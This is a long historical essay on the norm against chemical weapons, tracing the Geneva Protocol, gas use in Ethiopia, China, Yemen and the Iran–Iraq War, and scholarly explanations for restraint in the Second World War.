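Many governments narrowed the promise further when they joined. They attached reservations, formal statements limiting what a country accepts, under which the Protocol would no longer bind them towards an enemy who broke it. Some extended this to the enemy's allies. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* explains that these reservations, rather than the Protocol's own words, made it a no-first-use rule, a promise not to use a weapon unless the enemy uses it first.

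This made stockpiles useful as well as legal, since a government that meant to retaliate needed gas. It also made the Protocol much easier to accept, because a country that joined gave up only the right to use gas first and kept the weapons to retaliate. According to Zanders, governments that had promised not to use gas first also gradually found it harder to justify spending on preparations to attack with it.

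The United States had proposed the Protocol but stayed outside it for half a century. Ratifying a treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators, so a determined minority can block one. Fries's Service, veterans and the chemical industry campaigned against the Protocol. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online exhibit, lists opponents' arguments, including that newspapers had exaggerated the terror of gas, that people feared it only because it was new, and that a ban would help governments that armed in secret. The Senate sent the Protocol back to its foreign relations committee without voting on it.

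The United States had ratified the Washington treaty, which contained almost the same ban as the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol probably stalled in the Senate because opponents of the ban, who had been slow to organise in 1922, were ready by 1926. President Truman withdrew it from the Senate in 1947, and President Nixon sent it back in 1970. By then senators were arguing over whether it covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The Senate approved it in December 1974, after the Ford administration had agreed to give up the first use of herbicides in war and, with some exceptions, of tear gas.

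### Price's argument from chance

The political scientist Richard Price thinks this history could easily have gone differently. He and Tannenwald see the 1899 ban as one piece of luck, because later delegates could believe they were merely repeating it.

The texts support him. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles treated the use of gas as already prohibited, Elihu Root cited both Versailles and the Hague agreements, and the Geneva Protocol borrowed its wording from the 1922 Washington treaty. The Trench quotes Sir Robert Borden, the Canadian delegate at Washington, who said that the new rule only reaffirmed existing law and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare.

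But the debates at Geneva show that not everyone believed the Protocol was repeating old law, and those who doubted it had good reason. No earlier agreement had banned all gas for everyone. The 1899 Declaration covered only shells, Versailles restrained only Germany, and the Washington treaty was not in force. The claim was therefore partly a fiction, but it was useful because delegates who had no instructions to make a new rule could more easily sign an old one. Price is probably right that the precedent mattered, but it seems to have worked more by giving the delegates a way to agree than by misleading them.

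After the war, chemical companies in America and Britain wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both encouraged alarming stories about the power of gas. In March 1921 the *New York Times* reported, on information from the Chemical Warfare Service, that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Price and Tannenwald argue that such stories backfired by making people want a ban instead of better preparations. The lobbyists then reversed themselves, and in 1926, as the Senate considered the Protocol, the president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's fear of gas on "hysteria and propaganda".

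This would be a constructed shock, and an unusual one because the lobbyists behind it wanted more gas. It is hard to judge how much effect it had. Price and Tannenwald suggest that without the scare, gas might not have reached the international agenda at all. Yet Britain had raised the issue at the League on humanitarian grounds in July 1920, eight months before the story about the three drops. Writers on air power also independently frightened people by recommending gas attacks from aircraft. The lobbyists probably strengthened a fear that already existed.

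Zanders's account adds chance events that Price's argument does not need but that support the same conclusion. If the United States had ratified the 1919 arms-trade treaty, there would have been no Geneva conference in 1925. If France had accepted the submarine rules, the ban would have taken effect three years earlier, with different members.

### Other explanations

One rival explanation is that people recoil from poison by nature. Price and Tannenwald attribute this view to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum, who traced the aversion to human genes, and they reject it as implausible. The best evidence for it is that similar rules appeared in very different cultures. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* mentions a prohibition on poisoned weapons in the *Manusmriti*, a Hindu legal text more than two thousand years old. An inborn disgust might well make a ban easier to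 teach, but it cannot explain why feelings about gas changed so much within a few years, or why more than a thousand people around Congress willingly breathed chlorine to treat their colds.

The horror of the trenches is a better explanation, and Root appealed to it at Washington. But it fits poorly with the fact that the experts who knew gas best were the ones who wanted to keep it. It also does not explain why governments singled out gas. Shells had killed far more men, and the Washington conference put no limits on the use of aircraft, although they too had killed civilians. The war made gas familiar to everyone, and without the war neither Hughes nor Burton could have claimed that the civilised world had condemned gas. But much of the fear in the 1920s was that a fleet of aircraft would gas a city, which had not happened, and that fear came partly from memory and partly from forecasts.

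Others say that governments banned gas because it was of little military use, since it had not decided the war and a good mask stopped much of it. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies often judged gas useful, and *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* cites a written American admission that the United States would lose a material advantage if gas warfare ended. The experts at Washington clearly thought gas had some military use.

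A modified version of this explanation is harder to dismiss. Governments did not need to think gas useless to accept a ban that restricted them little, and this one left them their factories, their stocks and the right to retaliate. Borden's remark that the rule would not prevent preparations fits this explanation, and Price and Tannenwald themselves say that the Washington delegates thought the ban unimportant for that reason. France's conduct fits too. It would not ratify a treaty that limited its submarines, but it signed the gas ban at Geneva once the two issues were separate, and agreed to be the Protocol's depositary.

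## 1935 to 1945: gas against Ethiopia and China, and restraint between the great powers

Italy broke the Geneva Protocol ten years after signing it. The dictator Benito Mussolini had intended to use gas from the start. Carnevale's *Proteste inascoltate* (2023) records that on 30 December 1934 he decided to invade Ethiopia by the following October and called for absolute superiority in artillery and gas. Italian troops crossed the border on 3 October 1935. Ethiopia had joined the Protocol two weeks earlier, so each country had promised not to use gas on the other, and neither seems to have attached a reservation.

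### Ethiopia

*The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) finds no reliable report of gas before December 1935, when an Ethiopian offensive cut some of the Italians' supply lines. Italian aircraft, which controlled the sky, then dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas on the Takkaze valley in the north. The aircraft also used mustard gas, first in bombs and later from spray tanks. Most Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothes and went barefoot or in sandals, which left much of their skin exposed. Italian commanders used the gas to protect the flanks of their advance and to break up Ethiopian units, and it helped turn the campaign in their favour. The Ethiopian government listed thirteen attacks between 22 December 1935 and 7 April 1936.

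Nobody knows how many people the gas harmed. A 1941 American intelligence bulletin counted 4,336 bombs filled with mustard gas and 540 filled with an arsenic irritant designed to get through masks. The Dublin Review of Books puts the total at more than 300 tons of chemicals. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas. The Ethiopian government's 1946 count, cited in Mattioli (2003), gives 275,000 soldiers and civilians dead by May 1936, so the Soviet figures may be far too low.

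Foreign military observers and Red Cross doctors in Ethiopia described the smell of the gas and the wounds it caused, so Europeans could read about the attacks as they happened. In June 1936, after Italy had annexed the country, Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations that groups of up to eighteen aircraft had soaked soldiers, women, children, cattle, rivers and fields in a "fine, death-dealing rain". He accused the League's members of breaking their Covenant, under which a war against one member counted as a war against all, and blamed them for letting Italy ship troops through the Suez Canal.

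The League had imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but the sanctions excluded oil, and members dropped them in July 1936. The League made decisions by consensus, and its strongest members, Britain and France, saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. Italy did not officially admit using gas until 1996.

Italian forces kept using gas after the annexation. In April 1939 they besieged resistance fighters in a cave at Amazegna Washa, where the fighters' families and people from nearby villages had also taken shelter. According to the newspaper il manifesto, the troops spent a week trying artillery, tear gas and flame-throwers without success. A chemical platoon then set off twelve containers of mustard gas at the entrance. The New York Review of Books reports that well over a thousand people probably died, from the gas or in executions after the surrender.

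### China

Japan used gas widely in its war against China, which began in July 1937. It had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so the treaty did not bind it, but it still hid what it was doing. The army made mustard gas and other agents on the island of Ōkunoshima. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII* reports historian Yuki Tanaka's finding that the government took the island off its maps in 1939. After the war the island became a holiday resort known for its rabbits, which Doglia (2018) thinks helped people forget the factory.

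The Japanese army destroyed most of its records after the defeat, so historians have had to piece together what it did. Wakabayashi describes an American wartime file on mustard gas, chlorine and lewisite attacks between 1937 and 1941, some of them large. Army documents that researchers found in the 1980s confirm two of the locations in the file. In 2019 The Japan Times reported the first known account by a Japanese gas unit of its own attacks. The unit had used blister and sneezing agents in northern China in 1939.

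In 1946 the Chinese Nationalist government counted 1,312 Japanese uses of gas and 36,968 casualties, the figures usually cited. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* explains that they are too low because the government counted almost only attacks on its own regular army, which left out Japanese operations against guerrillas, most of them communists. The government would also have missed attacks on civilians such as the one at Beituan, in Hebei province, which caused more than 800 casualties.

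On 5 June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt said publicly that he had authoritative reports of Japanese gas attacks in China. His *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* warned that if Japan persisted, the United States would respond as though Japan had attacked Americans, with "retaliation in kind and in full measure". The United States never carried out this threat. In *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, the historian Richard Overy agrees with her that the Allies lacked firm proof. But they did not try very hard to get it. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) finds that British commanders had convincing reports in 1942 and ignored them because they feared that Japan would use gas in India. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the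 evidence.

### Who counted as civilised

To excuse its use of gas, Italy accused Ethiopian soldiers of using expanding bullets and attacking non-combatants, and argued that the Protocol did not forbid gas in reprisal for war crimes. It also argued that Ethiopia was not worthy of "the rank of a civilized nation", a phrase that Price and Tannenwald quote. At the same time, Italian soldiers sometimes forced captured foreign medical staff to sign statements that nobody had used gas.

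That last excuse drew on how governments had talked about the ban since 1899, when they first limited it to wars among themselves. Price and Tannenwald argue that calling gas uncivilised made it harder for industrial countries to use it on one another, since each wanted to count as civilised, but easier to use it on people they did not regard as civilised. The excuse had no basis in the Protocol, because Ethiopia was a party to it and had belonged to the League since 1923. Even so, other governments in practice cared less about Ethiopians, as Italy was asking them to.

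However, Italy did not revive the claim that gas was humane. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the taboo was getting stronger. The evidence is modest, because a government that denies using gas can hardly argue that its use was humane.

Some people in the 1930s thought the attacks on Ethiopia meant that armies would routinely use gas in the next big war. Others thought Europeans would fight each other by different rules from those they followed in the colonies, and they were right about gas.

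### Murder by gas in the camps

Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas, most of them Jews, in extermination camps such as Treblinka and Auschwitz. The killers used carbon monoxide and Zyklon B, a pesticide that gives off hydrogen cyanide. The norm against gas on the battlefield did not protect these victims. It concerned what armies did to each other, and the Protocol dealt only with war between its parties.

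The British politician Julian Lewis writes in *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) that the Nazis gassed Jews because Jews could not hit back. This explains why no threat deterred the murderers, but not why they wanted to kill. The gassing in the camps also makes it very hard to believe that Hitler's government refrained from using gas on the battlefield for moral reasons.

### Fear of retaliation

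When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, but both still expected gas attacks. Neither used gas against the other, and historians usually attribute this to some mixture of fear, unprepared armies, law and public revulsion.

The threats of retaliation were public and credible. In September 1940 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, ordered plans for gas attacks on German civilians. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes his words, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The Royal Air Force (RAF) later built up its stock of gas bombs and listed German cities to attack. In June 1943 Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first, but threatened to retaliate against Axis munitions centres and seaports if the enemy did. A newspaper in the Utah Digital Newspapers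 archive counted this as his third warning in a year. Berlin radio denied any plan to use gas and accused the Americans of wanting an excuse to use weapons "barred by international agreements", as the Grey River Argus reported in *No Gas Warfare* (1943).

The pattern of use fits this explanation well. Italy and Japan used gas on Ethiopians and Chinese, who could not retaliate in kind, but not on British or American troops, who could.

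In July 1944, Germany was firing flying bombs at London, and Churchill expected larger rockets to follow. In a minute of 6 July he told his chiefs of staff that the Germans had not used gas only because they feared retaliation. He wanted to exploit that fear, and added: "What is to their detriment is to our advantage." He asked for a study "in cold blood by sensible people". The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* describes a plan to drench 100 German cities with phosgene and mustard gas, and quotes his instruction that "if we do it, let us do it one hundred per cent".

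On 26 July the chiefs reported, on purely military grounds, that starting a gas war would do Britain more harm than good. Churchill replied that he was "not at all convinced", but gave way. He never ordered the first use of gas, and Langworth (2015) calls it a myth that he favoured it. But Churchill's minute discussed the advantage of facing an enemy who fears retaliation, so he was asking for more than a plan to retaliate.

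### Unprepared armies and military culture

Germany was less ready for gas warfare than its enemies feared. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, explains that many of Germany's newest agents had not yet been made into usable weapons when the war began. Quick victories with conventional weapons, and later shortages of raw materials, discouraged the army from catching up. He adds that fear of Allied retaliation also significantly influenced the armed forces.

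Price and Tannenwald reply that unpreparedness itself needs explaining. In their view, armies neglected gas largely because law and public opinion had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. Legro's 1994 article instead attributes the neglect to organisational culture. He argues that an armed service has settled beliefs about how to win wars and neglects weapons that do not fit them. German officers believed in fast movement and encirclement, and gas clogged supply lines and slowed their own troops. British officers remembered gas as a technical business that had brought civilian chemists into the army. The RAF could have delivered gas, but did not want to carry fewer explosive and incendiary bombs.

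Legro tests this idea on accidents, which could easily have started a gas war:

- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their commanders decided that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and otherwise ignored the reports.
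- In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About a thousand civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored medical reports and tried to keep the gas secret.
- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell set off an Allied gas store, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

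Fear of retaliation also explains much of this, since commanders who dreaded a gas war would have hushed up such incidents too. Legro replies that fear should have made both sides jumpy rather than trusting, because gas works best as a surprise and whoever waits suffers most. That is a fair point, but it does not rule out fear. The officers who disliked gas were often the same ones who feared it, and either feeling would have led them to look for innocent explanations.

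Military culture best explains why Churchill failed to persuade his military chiefs to use gas in July 1944. Legro finds that the chiefs, led by the RAF, did not want to replace conventional bombs, which they trusted, with gas. Britain already had gas bombs and a target list, so unpreparedness cannot explain the decision, and the chiefs' report did not mention moral objections.

### Law and revulsion

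The evidence that law and revulsion mattered is less direct. The historian Christopher Capozzola, interviewed in Dizikes's *Historian discusses the longstanding 'taboo' against chemical weapons* (2013), considers fear of condemnation the main reason governments have avoided gas. He thinks leaders usually turn to it when they are desperate or believe the world is not watching. Japan's secrecy in China fits this view, but Italy used gas in front of foreign observers and was not close to defeat.

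Overy thinks that world opinion made Britain and the United States hesitate, but that they might have used gas if they had thought it necessary. In 1940 Churchill considered using gas on German troops if they landed in southern England, a few months before he wrote that Britain should never use it first. Law and revulsion probably did more to make anyone who proposed gas justify it than to set a limit that leaders would never cross.

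### The American war against Japan

The Pacific war is a better test of these explanations than the war in Europe, because Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States with gas, and there was a strong military case for using gas against Japanese caves and tunnels. American troops instead burned the defenders alive with flamethrowers, and Legro remarks that some people thought gas illegitimate for the same task. The Italians at Amazegna Washa also faced defenders in a cave who could do little to retaliate, and they used mustard gas.

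The law did not stop the Americans either. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, and by Roosevelt's own account Japan had already used gas on an American ally. Roosevelt could have carried out his 1942 threat and called it retaliation. He did not, which is the best evidence from the war that something besides deterrence restrained him. His own dislike of gas may have been the reason. Overy says he respected the spirit of the Protocol, and his public promises would have made it embarrassing to change course.

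After Roosevelt died in April 1945, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. Planners hoped that gas would reduce the heavy American losses they expected in an invasion of Japan. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, draws on psychological studies of how people trade off values they hold sacred to argue that a leader may become ready to break a taboo when it conflicts with another norm. For Marshall, that norm was presumably the duty to spare his own soldiers.

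Japan surrendered in August, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so nobody had to decide whether to use gas in an invasion. Price and Tannenwald can fairly cite the cave fighting as a case of restraint without deterrence. But Marshall's proposal suggests this restraint depended on who was in charge and how many American lives seemed to be at stake.

### The failure to ban bombing from the air

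Bombing and gas started from nearly the same legal position. The Hague conference of 1899 also prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates expected steerable airships to be more accurate. Britain refused to ratify the ban. By 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy's supremacy, and it wanted to extend the prohibition. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed an extension. Too few governments ratified one for it to have any effect. Delegates did change the rules of land warfare to forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered aircraft.

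Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in November 1911, during its war with Turkey. By 1918 all the main powers had bombed enemy cities. France justified its first large air raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that the factories made poison gas. Governments also used bombers against rebels. Churchill authorised aerial bombardment three times as a minister in the early 1920s, first against the Irish Republican Army, as Gilbert recounts in *Churchill and Bombing Policy* (2021).

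The Washington conference of 1922 agreed to ban gas and referred bombing to a commission of lawyers. The commission's rules of 1923 forbade bombing to terrorise civilians or to destroy non-military private property, but the great powers never adopted them. At the League's disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. Other governments rejected the plan, partly because civil aircraft could have been used as bombers instead.

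These failed efforts had some lasting influence. The League cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and the powers promised to spare civilians at the start of the Second World War. A Japanese court still treated the rules as customary law in 1963. But governments did not formally agree on rules for air attacks on land targets until they added a protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977.

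The promises of 1939 collapsed quickly. Historians disagree about whether the German raids on Warsaw and Rotterdam broke them, since both cities were arguably defended. In May 1940 Britain began bombing the Ruhr, Germany's industrial region, and Germany did not reply in kind. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and bombed the city, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 aircraft to bomb Berlin. Legro thinks Churchill had good reason to suspect that the German raid was a mistake and may have wanted an excuse. From 1942 Britain bombed German residential districts, and in 1945 American aircraft killed about 80,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

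Fear of retaliation did not stop the bombing of cities, so it cannot explain why the great powers bombed each other but did not use gas on each other. A lack of horror at bombing cannot explain it either, since the bombing of the Spanish town of Guernica in 1937 caused an outcry well before the worst raids. The 1925 treaty strengthened the restraint on gas, but governments could have adopted the air rules too. They did not, mainly because several of them expected to want bombers.

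The armed services' differing preferences explain more. The RAF had built its doctrine on bombing the enemy's industry and morale, and Hugh Trenchard, its chief for most of the 1920s, put the effect on morale at twenty times the physical damage. It had schools, careers and aircraft designed for that purpose. No British or German service was similarly committed to gas. As a result, British leaders treated stray bombs on London as a reason to bomb Berlin, while German officers treated mustard gas at Jasło as somebody's mistake.

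The rule against gas was probably also easier to keep because it was clearer than the rule against bombing civilians. An army either uses gas or does not. Bombing a railway yard was legal and bombing the houses beside it was not, but crews in 1940 often could not hit the yard without hitting the houses. Governments could therefore move from military targets to whole cities by small steps, claiming at each step that they were still attacking something military. They could not have started using gas so gradually. Even so, commanders on both sides had to ignore several breaches to preserve the rule against gas.

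## 1963 to 1989: Yemen, Vietnam and the Iran–Iraq War

Egypt was the next government to use gas repeatedly, and like Italy and Japan it used gas on people who could not retaliate with gas. In 1962 army officers overthrew Yemen's ruler, Imam Muhammad al-Badr, and northern tribes took up arms to restore him. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent 70,000 soldiers to defend the new republic. According to *Forgotten Gas Attacks in Yemen Haunt Syria Crisis* (Orkaby, 2013), Nasser grew desperate as the guerrilla war went badly and hoped gas would terrorise villagers into submission.

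### Yemen

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egyptian CW Attacks on Yemen* (2016) lists a raid as early as 8 June 1963, when aircraft dropped eight chemical bombs on one village. The first bombs were crude, but Orkaby reports that better ones arrived from the Soviet Union in January 1964. He names mustard gas as the likely agent, but he also describes victims who died within an hour with no marks on their skin, and autopsies that found fluid in the lungs. Mustard gas usually kills more slowly and blisters the skin, so some of the bombs probably held a choking agent.

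In January 1967 an air raid on the village of Ketaf killed about 120 people, many of them women and children. The International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to all sides about the "alleged use" of gas, without naming Egypt. Its annual report, ICRC (1967), explains that it did not publicise what its delegates saw, for the sake of the people they were helping. But one of its reports became public in Washington that July. According to Facts on File's *Yemeni Civil War* (1967), the main finding was that Egyptian aircraft had killed 318 people in gas attacks on five villages on three days in May. Orkaby puts gas deaths for the whole war in the hundreds, and the 1967 figures suggest a total at the top of that range.

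Other governments had reasons to leave Egypt alone. The Soviet Union blocked any condemnation of its ally in the UN Security Council. According to Diplomatic Courier's *The Tenuous Taboo*, Norway, Sweden and Denmark did not want to endanger their trade with Egypt or their shipping through the Suez Canal. President Kennedy's ambassador raised Egypt's use of gas with Nasser in private. Nasser denied using it, then said that his commanders in the field made their own decisions. President Johnson later withdrew economic aid, partly because of the gas, and this seems to have been the only penalty Egypt faced.

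Britain at first doubted that gas had been used in Yemen, and later made excuses for not acting. In 1963 the foreign secretary told Parliament he understood that the UN had no evidence of gas attacks (Hansard, 1963). In February 1967 a minister, George Thomson, admitted that reports "strongly suggest" gas had been used, but said Britain had to limit the matters on which it took the lead at the UN (Hansard, 1967). U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, said he could not investigate unless a member country asked him to. This was a weak excuse, since Hansard's *Yemen (Poison Gas)* records that Saudi Arabia had asked him to intervene and that Egypt was willing to accept an investigation.

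Egypt's chemical attacks in Yemen ended because Israel defeated Egypt in June 1967 and Nasser needed his soldiers at home. The imam's side had published gruesome photographs of the victims, so governments could not claim they didn't know. The attacks still did not change those governments' minds, which is evidence against the view that disasters do.

### The dispute over Vietnam

The UN paid far more attention to the US use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1966 Hungary told the General Assembly that the Geneva Protocol and other international law prohibited both in war. According to *Geneva Protocol*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States replied that the Protocol did not apply to nontoxic gases or chemical herbicides. The disagreement arose from the Protocol's vague phrase "or other gases".

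In 1969 U Thant asked governments to affirm that the ban covered every chemical weapon, including tear gas. The Swedish ambassador, Alva Myrdal, argued that if armies could use nonlethal chemicals, they might escalate to lethal ones. She saw no inconsistency in letting police use tear gas on rioters, because policing is not war. Some of the history supports her argument. Armies tried irritants in 1914 before they turned to chlorine, and Iraq used riot control agents against Iran in 1982, a year before it used mustard gas. American forces in Vietnam, however, did not escalate to lethal chemicals.

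American officials replied that tear gas could save lives. Henry Kissinger wrote to President Ford, in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that he wanted to keep it for defensive situations. This was a much narrower version of the 1920s claim that gas was humane, since he did not extend it to lethal agents.

On 16 December 1969 the Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to condemn the use of all chemical and biological agents in international wars as contrary to international law. Australia, Portugal and the United States voted against. The Americans said the Assembly should not interpret treaties by resolution. France and many others who abstained agreed with the broad reading of the Protocol but disliked the resolution for other reasons. The British government had held in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas. In 1970 it said this was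 still its view, but that the ban did not cover CS, a modern tear gas that it considered harmless.

Egypt, Iraq and Iran all voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969), two years after Egypt's last raids in Yemen.

President Nixon had announced three weeks before the vote that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate. He also renounced biological weapons and the first use of incapacitating chemicals. But the Senate's foreign relations committee would not accept his view that the Protocol left out tear gas and herbicides, and it shelved the treaty in 1971. In December 1974 Fred Iklé, the head of the government's arms control agency, brought the committee a compromise. As Iklé explained in his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Ford would keep the American reading of the Protocol,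 but would renounce two things as national policy:

- the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around American bases;
- the first use of tear gas and other riot control agents, except to save lives in defensive situations. Iklé's examples were rioting prisoners of war, attackers who hid behind civilians, rescues of downed aircrew, and convoys under attack behind the front.

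The president also had to approve any use in advance. Senators asked what would stop a later president from loosening these limits. Iklé answered that there was no formal legal obstacle, but that the political repercussions could be extremely grave. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States became a party in April 1975.

The Americans thus changed their policy without conceding the legal point, and scholars still disagree about how to classify the war. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* describes "systematic" American use of chemical weapons in Vietnam, whereas Price and Tannenwald list the war among those in which an army did not use them although its enemy could not retaliate in kind. They apply different definitions to the same facts. The Chemical Weapons Convention later rejected the American position on tear gas, though the problem of tear gas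 in war returned in Ukraine. Throughout the dispute, neither side claimed that lethal gas was acceptable.

### Iraq's use of gas against Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, expecting to win within days. By 1982 the Iranians had driven its army back and were sending waves of infantry against its lines. Iraq had better weapons but fewer men, and it used gas to compensate for its smaller numbers.

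The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), which draws on its inspectors' work, traces the programme from a small laboratory in 1971 to large-scale production from 1981. Iraq bought equipment and chemicals abroad in the name of the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. FAS's *Chemical Weapons Programs* dates Iraq's first use of mustard gas to mid-1983 and of tabun, a nerve agent, to March 1984. No army had used a nerve agent in war before. Iraq later added sarin. Iranian accounts reported in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* put the first Iraqi chemical attacks as early as January 1981.

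Iraqi planners chose the agent to suit the task. Mustard gas lingers, so they used it to keep Iranian troops out of an area. Sarin disperses quickly, so they fired it at front lines that their own soldiers were about to cross. Iraq later declared that it had made about 3,850 tons of agent by 1991 and had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in the war with Iran. Inspectors could not fully check these figures because Iraq said it had destroyed many of the records.

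Iran complained to the UN in November 1983. The following March the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland. The *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) describes bombs with steel casings only one or two millimetres thick, too thin for ordinary explosive bombs. The specialists watched Iranian volunteers draw liquid from an unexploded bomb, and laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified it as mustard gas. The laboratories also found tabun, a nerve agent, in a second sample. This was weaker evidence because the Iranians had collected the sample themselves, but a UN team in 1986 again found that Iraq was using nerve gas, along with much larger amounts of mustard gas.

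The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* cites an estimate that Iraq's gas attacks exposed 100,000 Iranians. Nearly 30,000 of them were still receiving follow-up treatment more than three decades later. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht with chemical weapons, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000, according to *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024). Asadzade calls this the first chemical attack aimed at a purely civilian population, but Yemeni villagers had suffered such attacks two decades earlier.

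### Halabja

In March 1988 Kurdish rebels and Iranian troops captured the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja. On 16 March Iraqi forces attacked it with gas. Asadzade puts the dead at about 5,000, Middle East Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* at up to 5,000 civilians, and Wikipedia's *Anfal campaign* at 3,200 to 5,000. Even the lowest figure is about three times the usual estimate for Ypres, where the victims were soldiers. The attack came during Anfal, a wider campaign against Iraq's Kurds. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq's Crime Of Genocide* (1994) estimates that Anfal killed between 50,000 and 100,000 people and concludes that it was genocide.

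Some Iraqi officers later claimed that both sides had used gas at Halabja, but the Wilson Center article finds no attempt in captured Iraqi records to blame Iran for Halabja or to claim that Iran used gas first in the war. Iran did make more than twenty tons of mustard gas in 1987 and 1988. It told other governments that it had never put any into weapons, but in 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found Iranian shells and bombs filled with it. It is still unclear whether Iran used mustard gas in battle.

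The gas attack on Halabja probably helped Iraq. Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the acting commander of Iran's forces, recalled that it frightened even the leaders of the Revolutionary Guard, who realised they could not protect a large city such as Tabriz. Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire that summer, citing Iraq's gas and Iran's inability to counter it as one of his reasons. Iran was also short of volunteers and money, and Iraq had new missiles that could reach Tehran. But Iraq's government believed that gas had achieved its main purpose, so it is hard to argue that governments avoid gas only because it does not work.

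### How governments responded

The Security Council was slow to say who was responsible. In 1984 the specialists' instructions were to find out whether gas had been used, not who had used it. In 1985 the Council said it was "appalled" that Iranian soldiers had been gassed, and urged both countries to obey humanitarian law. A statement issued in its name in March 1986 identified Iraqi forces as the users, but none of its resolutions, which carry more legal weight, ever did.

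After Halabja the UN became vaguer about who was using gas. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reports that in April Pérez de Cuéllar declined to say which country had used it, though he had formally accused Iraq two years earlier. In *Security Council resolution 612 (1988)*, adopted in May, the Council condemned the continuing attacks and said it expected "both sides" to stop. In *Resolution 620 (1988)*, adopted on 26 August after the fighting had ended, it did note that the attacks on Iranians had grown more intense. It also promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" against anyone who used gas in future, which left Iraq's past attacks unpunished.

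Many Western governments saw Iraq as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran. The United States knew about Iraq's gas attacks and still gave it maps and images of Iranian troop positions, which Asadzade thinks were instrumental in planning some of the worst attacks. Iran had also made itself unpopular by taking hostages, attacking neutral shipping and rejecting Iraq's offer of a ceasefire in 1982.

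Governments did restrict trade, and in 1985 several of them formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls on chemicals that could be turned into weapons. According to the Wilson Center, Iraq had met no obstacles in buying what it needed before 1984. But by the UN's account, Iraq had made only hundreds of tons of agent by the end of 1984, so it must have produced most of its 3,850 tons after the controls began.

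In September 1988 President Reagan asked governments to meet about the damage to the norm, and France invited them to Paris in January 1989. Hansard (1989) records that all 149 countries present agreed on the final declaration. They promised not to use chemical weapons, reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and backed the talks in Geneva on a complete ban. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* argues that the war had sped up those talks. The declaration condemned the use of gas in general terms and imposed no penalties.

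### Iraq's excuses

Iraq did not always hide its use of chemical weapons. In February 1984 an Iraqi press release warned the Iranians that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide". But Iraq openly admitted using the weapons only in 1988, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said that Iran had started it. Iraqi leaders still professed support for the ban but claimed a right to defend their territory, and Aziz told European listeners, "You are living on a civilized continent."

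Price and Tannenwald see in this remark the old idea that the ban belonged to civilised countries. Italy had used that idea against its victims, while Aziz used it to excuse his own country. Like Italy, Iraq never claimed that gas was humane. Price and Tannenwald again read this as a sign that the taboo was strengthening, because Iraq broke the rule without reopening the argument about whether the rule was right.

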